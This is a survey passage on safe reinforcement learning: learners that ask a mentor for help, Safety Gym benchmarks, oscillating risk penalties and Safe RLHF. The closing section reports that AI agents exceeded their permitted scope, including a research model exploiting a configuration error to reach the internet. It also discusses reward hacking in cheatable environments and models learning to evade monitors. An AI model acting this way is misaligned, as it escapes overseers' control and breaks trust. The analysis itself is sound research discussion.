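Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, the worst-case regret tends to 1 for any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions. This means there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The construction draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is riskiest in the middle of the section and has no risk at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating the similarity assumption. Advice about one section therefore doesn't help in any other.

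As an example with our own numbers, suppose a run has a million rounds and 10,000 sections, with L = 1, and the learner may ask 100 questions. At least 99% of the sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the learner takes about 495,000 wrong actions, so these risks add up to about 12.4, and the learner's chance of survival is about 1 in 240,000.

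Every learner fails if the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. With too few sections, the learner can ask about each one. With as many sections as rounds, the similarity assumption keeps the risks so small that, for L = 1, a learner that was wrong every time would still have at least a 60% chance of survival.

### When the mentor can be learned

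The construction depends on a mentor whose policy can follow any pattern of choices. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. They give two versions of this assumption, each for a different kind of adversary.

- If the adversary chooses each input exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right.
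- If the adversary only chooses the probabilities of the inputs, and cannot concentrate them too much, a finite VC dimension is enough. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of choices.

The policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", one for each value of c, have VC dimension 1, because none of them brakes for a distant obstacle and ignores a nearer one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can place an obstacle in the middle of the remaining range for c, declare the learner's choice wrong, and repeat this indefinitely, halving the range each time. An adversary that can only choose the probabilities of different distances soon can't aim precisely enough to continue.

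The algorithm keeps weights on the policies, much as other algorithms weight experts, and updates them using the mentor's answers to questions it asks at random times. It also asks the mentor whenever the situation is unfamiliar. For example, if the weighted policies propose braking, the learner looks for an earlier input within a set distance of the present one for which the mentor also braked. If there is none, it asks.

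The weights limit how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance test limits the harm when it does. The regret is roughly the product of the two. For inputs described by a single number, a million rounds and L = 1, ignoring logarithms and constants:

1. The learner asks at random in about 10% of rounds, which leaves about 100 mistakes.
2. It treats an input as familiar only if it is within 0.0001 of a suitable earlier one, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001.
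3. The total added risk is at most about 0.01.
4. The unfamiliar inputs require at most about 10,000 further questions.

Over T rounds, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/3), but the permitted distance shrinks like T^(−2/3), so the total risk falls like T^(−1/3). The number of questions grows like T^(5/6).

### Harm that changes everything afterwards

So far, the only lasting consequence of an action has been catastrophe. In a Markov decision process, a mistake can also leave the learner stuck in a bad state without causing a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest case "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing shows which is which, so a learner without help cannot guarantee that it will choose the right one.

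Some research defines regret in a way that avoids the problem. It compares the learner with a good policy from the states the learner reaches, so a learner in Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a separate run of the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is close to T.

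The problem also disappears if every episode restarts from the same state, or if the learner has a baseline policy it can follow without help. Here the learner has neither restarts nor such a policy, and the number of states may be infinite.

The 2025 paper shows that a learner that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The argument relies on the fact that the learner never sees payoffs:

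1. Since the payoffs do not affect what the learner does, its small total regret holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption.
2. This includes payoffs that penalise moving towards states from which the mentor would do worse. So the total of such drift over the run is also small. Call it δ.
3. At any moment, the learner's states are then about as good as the mentor's, apart from a loss of at most about δ. Over T rounds, it loses at most about δT of the reward.

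If each state is described by one number and L = 1, then over a million rounds, leaving out the other constants, the learner asks about 32,000 random questions and disagrees with the mentor about 32 times. Each disagreement adds at most 0.001 to δ, so δ is about 0.032 and the lost reward is about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum. When a state is described by n numbers, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

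Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Vanessa Kosoy in 2019, need a finite number of states, so their learners can eventually ask about every one. But Kosoy's learner can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The learner in the 2025 paper has a guarantee only relative to the mentor, even if the mentor is mediocre.

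In practice, "irreversible" sometimes means only that the learner cannot recover alone. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) study robots that can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and it asks for help if the robot enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed less data and fewer interventions than existing methods. The robot can ask afterward because a person can put the object back. Help after a fatal crash would come too late, so the learner in the theory asks before it acts.

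### What if the mentor is unsafe?

All these guarantees compare the learner with the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in each round, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and a learner that does equally well has no regret.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application. They add that their bounds include rates of convergence, so they limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe even if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe.

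This is a reasonable reply for surgery, where an experienced surgeon can take over. It is less convincing for tasks that no person can do safely. The mentor must also answer before the learner acts, and nothing must go wrong while the learner waits. A backup driver with two seconds to respond may not respond in time.

### Can the learner tell what is unfamiliar?

The similarity assumption is hard to drop. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, even on inputs almost identical to earlier ones, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that this is impossible even for a simple class of policies and an adversary that chooses only probabilities.

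But real risks can change suddenly. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray should normally have similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption. According to the paper, a better description would represent the two spots as different. The learner needs only the distance from the present situation to the nearest relevant one it has asked about, not this description or the value of L.

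This answer still requires someone to supply a measure of distance that accounts for the jump at 3 mm. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem. In the earlier run with up to 10,000 unfamiliar inputs, even a detector that missed only one in a thousand would let up to ten through, and the theory would not limit the risk of acting on those.

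The learner also has to ask for help more often when describing a situation takes more features, because more situations can be unfamiliar. The table gives the growth rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Total regret, 2024 paper | Rounds with a question, 2024 paper | Rounds with a question, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 3% |
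| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 53% |

The last column also gives the share of the maximum reward that the 2025 learner may lose. An X-ray image contains far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee is useful only if a short description captures everything relevant to the risk.

Computation is another obstacle. The version for a finite VC dimension d approximates the class of policies with a list of up to (41/ε)^d policies. In the million-round example with one-number inputs, ε is 0.0001, so for d = 3 the list may contain about 7 × 10^16 policies. The 2025 paper says its algorithm is not ready for practical use. It suggests giving the learner data before it starts, so that it doesn't have to discover every familiar situation by asking for help.

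A system with enough prior knowledge might not need these methods. In a comment on Paul Christiano's post *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), Rohin Shah doubted that AI systems need to aim explicitly at avoiding catastrophic behaviour. He thought that even a system with low capability would know enough to avoid it in practice if it was corrigible, meaning roughly that it helps people to correct it. The learners in these theorems start with almost no knowledge of which actions are dangerous, so the results do not settle whether he is right about systems that start with a lot of it.

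### Caution without a mentor

If no mentor is available, a learner could decline to act when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies such a learner in a setting where a single action can cause irreparable harm. The paper proves impossibility results about exploration, but also gives a cautious algorithm that achieves sublinear regret without a mentor when the inputs follow a fixed distribution. The guarantee does not cover an adversary that chooses the inputs.

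The 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics suggests that a learner could also get information from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who recovers from food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. A learner that never observes payoffs cannot learn this way, so learning from such experiences would require a model in which the learner observes some of the harm it causes.

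## Risk thresholds in deep reinforcement learning: Safety Gym and language models

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to choose actions and to estimate the resulting reward and risk. Most attempts to add a risk threshold use a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty on risk during training.

The theorems in the earlier sections do not cover these systems. S-OPS, for instance, counts its visits to every state, but a robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state. Other proofs assume convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The learner also relies on a second network's estimates of risk, and nobody has proved a useful bound on the error in those estimates. So the evidence about these methods comes mostly from experiments.

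### Eighteen tasks for simulated robots

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. It has three robots, which are a simple one that moves on a flat surface, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal. Each pairing of robot and goal has two levels of danger, which makes 18 tasks. The dangers include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The simulator draws a new layout at the start of each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. There is no adversary, because the layouts come from a fixed distribution.

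An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every step with an unsafe contact has a risk of 1. Ray and colleagues set the threshold at an expected risk of 25 per episode, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps. They recommend three measures:

- the final policy's average reward per episode
- the final policy's average risk per episode
- the average risk per step over the whole of training, which should be at most 0.025

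The third measure is there because a robot that learns in the real world does damage while it learns. Training runs for the two simpler robots lasted 10 million steps, so even a rate of exactly 0.025 means 250,000 steps with unsafe contact.

The comparison covers five methods. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore risk, and their Lagrangian versions are primal-dual methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, aiming to stay within the threshold throughout training. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO's result set to 1.

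| Method | Final reward | Final risk above the threshold | Average risk during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Suppose PPO finishes a task with a risk of 125 per episode, which is 100 above the threshold. A score of 0.026 then means a final risk of about 28, and CPO's 0.593 means about 84. The Lagrangian versions came close to the threshold, but they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO did much worse on risk than it was designed to, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. They tuned all the methods by hand and ran each task only three times, so the ranking is not conclusive.

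The averages also obscure a failure on the Doggo tasks. PPO learned to walk and scored well, but PPO-Lagrangian earned 0% of PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%. Both Lagrangian methods nearly met the threshold, mostly because they didn't do the task.

The last column is harder to interpret because it is relative to PPO. Where PPO averages a risk of 200 per episode during training, a quarter of that is 50, twice the threshold. A method can therefore finish close to the threshold after a very unsafe training run. Ray and colleagues argued that methods that neither store old experience nor build a model of the environment are fundamentally limited, because they must keep having accidents to learn about them.

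### The benchmarks of 2026

Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared in 2023 and is now a common test. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster test that runs on graphics processors. They tested seven methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for most experiments and the same threshold of 25. A policy counts as safe if its risk per episode averages below 25 over 128 test episodes.

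None of the seven methods was best in every case. They included PPO-Lagrangian, a variant of it whose penalty on risk adjusts more responsively, and CRPO, which has no such penalty. CRPO updates the policy to increase reward when estimated risk is within the threshold and to reduce risk otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues also trained robots on camera images instead of sensor readings, and they conclude that learning safe policies from images is still largely unsolved.

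Each training run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the runs for Safety Gym's simpler robots. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would need about 19 months to take that many steps. Faster simulators reduce the time needed to find a policy that is safe by the end of training, but they provide little evidence about whether a robot could learn safely outside a simulator.

On some tasks, it is also still hard to meet the threshold while earning reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and compares rewards only among methods that meet the threshold. On the task where a car has to press buttons, one variant of the paper's method either missed the threshold or lost most of its reward.

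### Why the price on risk oscillates

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, suggest two reasons why a policy that has become safe might breach the threshold again. Once the policy is safe, the penalty on risk falls, so reward dominates the next updates and pulls the policy back over the threshold. The network that estimates reward may also be unreliable for safe behaviour, because it has learned mostly from unsafe or borderline behaviour.

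The first reason alone can cause an endless cycle, as a toy example shows. Let the threshold be 25, and let reward and risk balance when the penalty per unit of risk is 1. Each update changes the policy's risk by 20 × (1 − penalty), so risk rises when the penalty is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. The penalty then changes by 0.05 × net risk. We start with a risk of 25 and a penalty of 0.

| Update | Price before | Policy's risk | Net risk | Price after |
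|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 | +20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 45 | +20 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | −20 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

After six updates, the learner is back where it started, because the penalty on risk is the sum of past net risk and so always lags behind current risk. The penalty is still at its highest after update 3, when risk has already returned to 25, and this drives risk down to 5.

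*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020. They borrowed it from the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. It adjusts the penalty weight by adding one term based on the current net risk and another based on how fast the risk is changing.

In the toy example, the first term alone can stop the cycle. If the learner adds 0.05 times the latest net risk to the price, update 2 uses a price of 2 instead of 1, and risk returns to 25 at once and stays there. But if the learner adds 0.1 times the latest net risk and never lets the price go below 0, risk moves through 45, 5 and 25 and then repeats. The right setting depends on how strongly the policy responds to the price. For a neural network, nobody knows the strength of that response in advance, and it changes during training.

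Two papers from 2026 try to make Lagrangian training more stable. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a controller that also estimates and corrects for outside disturbances. The paper reports less oscillation, but only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* changes the objective so that the multiplier and the policy settle sooner.

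Liu and colleagues instead add a step that moves the policy towards safer actions. When an action's estimated risk is too high, their algorithm tries small random changes to the action, looks for one that lowers the estimated risk enough to justify the change, and trains the policy towards the changed action. They report far fewer breaches and smaller fluctuations on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with similar or better reward.

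This method relies on a network's estimates of risk, which can be wrong. Liu and colleagues subtract a single correction for the network's average error and describe this as a heuristic. A single correction cannot help much if the network overestimates the risk of some actions and underestimates that of others.

### How a good average hides bad episodes

In the toy example, risk averages exactly 25 over each cycle, so the violation is 0. But the policy's risk is 45 after two of the six updates, which gives a positive violation of 40 per cycle.

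The difference adds up over a training run. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10,000 episodes per run and updated the policy about every 30 episodes. With the toy cycle, about 3,300 of those 10,000 episodes would have an expected risk of 45, and the positive violation would be about 67,000. The average risk per step would still be 0.025, which is exactly the acceptable level.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish large swings from steady behaviour. They chose it because every unsafe step counts, including those below the threshold, and because equal total risk usually means equal harm. This is reasonable when harms add up, as with broken vases, but less so when large breaches are disproportionately harmful. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated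 anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm.

According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies measure only the reward and risk of the final policy and leave out training. In the toy example, the method would appear very safe in such a study if training stopped after update 5, but unsafe if it stopped after update 2.

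### A safety margin that shrinks

Zuo and colleagues present FlexDOME, a primal-dual method, and prove a theorem about its positive violation. The method aims below the threshold by a safety margin that starts large, when the learner knows little, and shrinks as the learner collects data.

Earlier methods also used margins, but their proofs offset the total margin against the total error. This does not work for positive violation. If the learner's error is 10 in one episode and 0 in the next, a margin of 5 in both episodes offsets the total error, but the first episode still breaches the threshold by 5. FlexDOME's margin therefore has to shrink no faster than the bound on each episode's error.

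A shrinking margin helps little unless the swings in risk shrink too. In the toy cycle, risk always rises 20 above its target, so the margin would have to stay at 20. FlexDOME reduces the swings in two ways. It rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, which prevents abrupt changes, and it pulls the weight on the risk penalty towards zero at every update, as Sun and colleagues' method does.

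As in that method, the pull lets a small breach persist. If the learner in the toy example removes a tenth of the price at each update, the swings die out, but risk settles at 27 instead of 25. With a margin of 2, the learner aims for 23 and ends up at 25. FlexDOME reduces both the pull and the margin over time, so the policy can approach the best safe policy.

The table compares three methods from Zuo and colleagues' survey. Regret here counts only episodes in which the learner earned less than the best safe policy, so good episodes cannot offset bad ones. The numbers leave out constants and logarithms.

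| Method | Regret after 10,000 episodes | Positive violation after 10,000 episodes | Does the policy itself settle down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMDPD | √T = 100 | √T = 100 | not guaranteed |
| UOpt-RPGP | T^(6/7) ≈ 2,700 | T^(6/7) ≈ 2,700 | yes |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) ≈ 2,200 | nearly constant | yes |

The last column matters because people usually deploy the final policy. Without a guarantee for that policy, training may cycle through policies that are good only on average and stop at a bad one.

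FlexDOME keeps violation nearly constant, but its regret is much higher than OMDPD's. It also assumes that rewards, risks and thresholds all follow fixed distributions, whereas OMDPD allows adversarial risks. FlexDOME requires that some policy keep risk strictly below the thresholds, and it uses the size of that gap, the Slater margin, to cap the Lagrange multiplier. The proof and the experiments cover only processes with finitely many states and actions. The paper explains why damping and a safety margin work well together, but its guarantees don't apply to a robot in Safety Gym.

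### A separate limit on harmful responses

Language models can also learn under a risk threshold. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer. But some responses, such as clear instructions for making a weapon, can be both helpful and harmful, and using a single preference score forces a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, separates helpfulness from harmlessness. People compare pairs of responses twice, once on each criterion. The helpfulness comparisons train a network that predicts reward, and the harmlessness comparisons train one that predicts risk. Dai and colleagues then train the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected risk within a threshold, using a penalty on risk whose weight changes during training.

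They would have preferred to limit every response, but this is difficult to guarantee, so they limited the average instead. In most of this literature the average is over time, but here it is over prompts and the responses to them, so harmless answers to ordinary questions can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones.

Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary and the responses to them have a net risk of −0.1. The other 1% ask for something dangerous, and the model always complies, with a net risk of +1. The average is

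0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.089

The model is well within the threshold, even though it gives a harmful answer to every dangerous request. If a malicious user sends only dangerous requests, the average net risk is +1. The threshold applies to the mix of prompts used in training, but after release users choose the prompts, and some users are adversaries.

From the second round of training, Dai and colleagues had people search for prompts that draw out harmful responses and added those prompts to the data, which gave dangerous prompts more weight in the average. In the example, the model would breach the threshold if dangerous prompts made up more than about 9% of the total. But because the threshold applies to the average, a rare type of attack could still succeed every time without breaching it.

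*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a prompt-response pair as safe only if its own risk is at or below the threshold. Positive violation counts only the breaches in the average, so it would give 0.01 in the example instead of −0.089, and adding harmless answers could not bring it to zero.

Later work has tried to strengthen the limit on the average itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its threshold. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, requires the model to meet the threshold with high probability.

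Suppose net risk lies between −1 and 1 and testers measure it on 1,000 random prompts. Hoeffding's inequality then gives them 95% confidence that the true average is at most 0.077 above the measured one. A cautious tester who requires the true average to be at most zero would therefore accept a model only if its measured average were −0.077 or lower. With 10,000 prompts, −0.024 would be enough. But a model with a measured average of −0.089 passes either test, even if it complies with every dangerous request. Testing more prompts does not fix this, because dangerous requests are too rare to raise the average much.

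Other successors change different parts of the method:

- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing price with a fixed penalty.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) covers models that also take images. It sets the price from a moving average of recent risk, which smooths out noise but adds a delay, and delay is what drives the toy cycle.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against risk while it generates a response. The paper also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of risk instead of only its average.

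All of these depend on a good measure of harm. Ray and colleagues discuss a similar objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general, which is that the threshold only moves the problem, because someone still has to specify the risk and a mistake there can make the system unsafe. They reply that a system can learn from people what counts as risk, as it can for reward. Safe RLHF does this, but a network trained on human comparisons can still misjudge a kind of harm that the comparisons rarely included. The model could then cause that harm while its measured harm stays within the threshold.

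### Stopping the training run

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their permitted scope and reached real computer systems. The companies responded partly by stopping some reinforcement learning rather than by adjusting a penalty on risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks and delayed some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments, which had mostly ended by 31 August. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a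 company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, a co-author of the Safety Gym paper and now Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay.

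A penalty on risk would not have been an easy substitute. Anthropic says that training environments which can be cheated, or which cannot be solved without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In the spring, it had flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. A form of cheating that nobody has recognised as harmful adds reward but no measured risk, so even a very large penalty has no effect on it. Penalising the harm that a monitor detects can also teach a model to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified its new monitor for training environments to avoid creating that incentive. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time. A single unresolved alert is therefore enough to pause the work, even if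 the average risk has been low.
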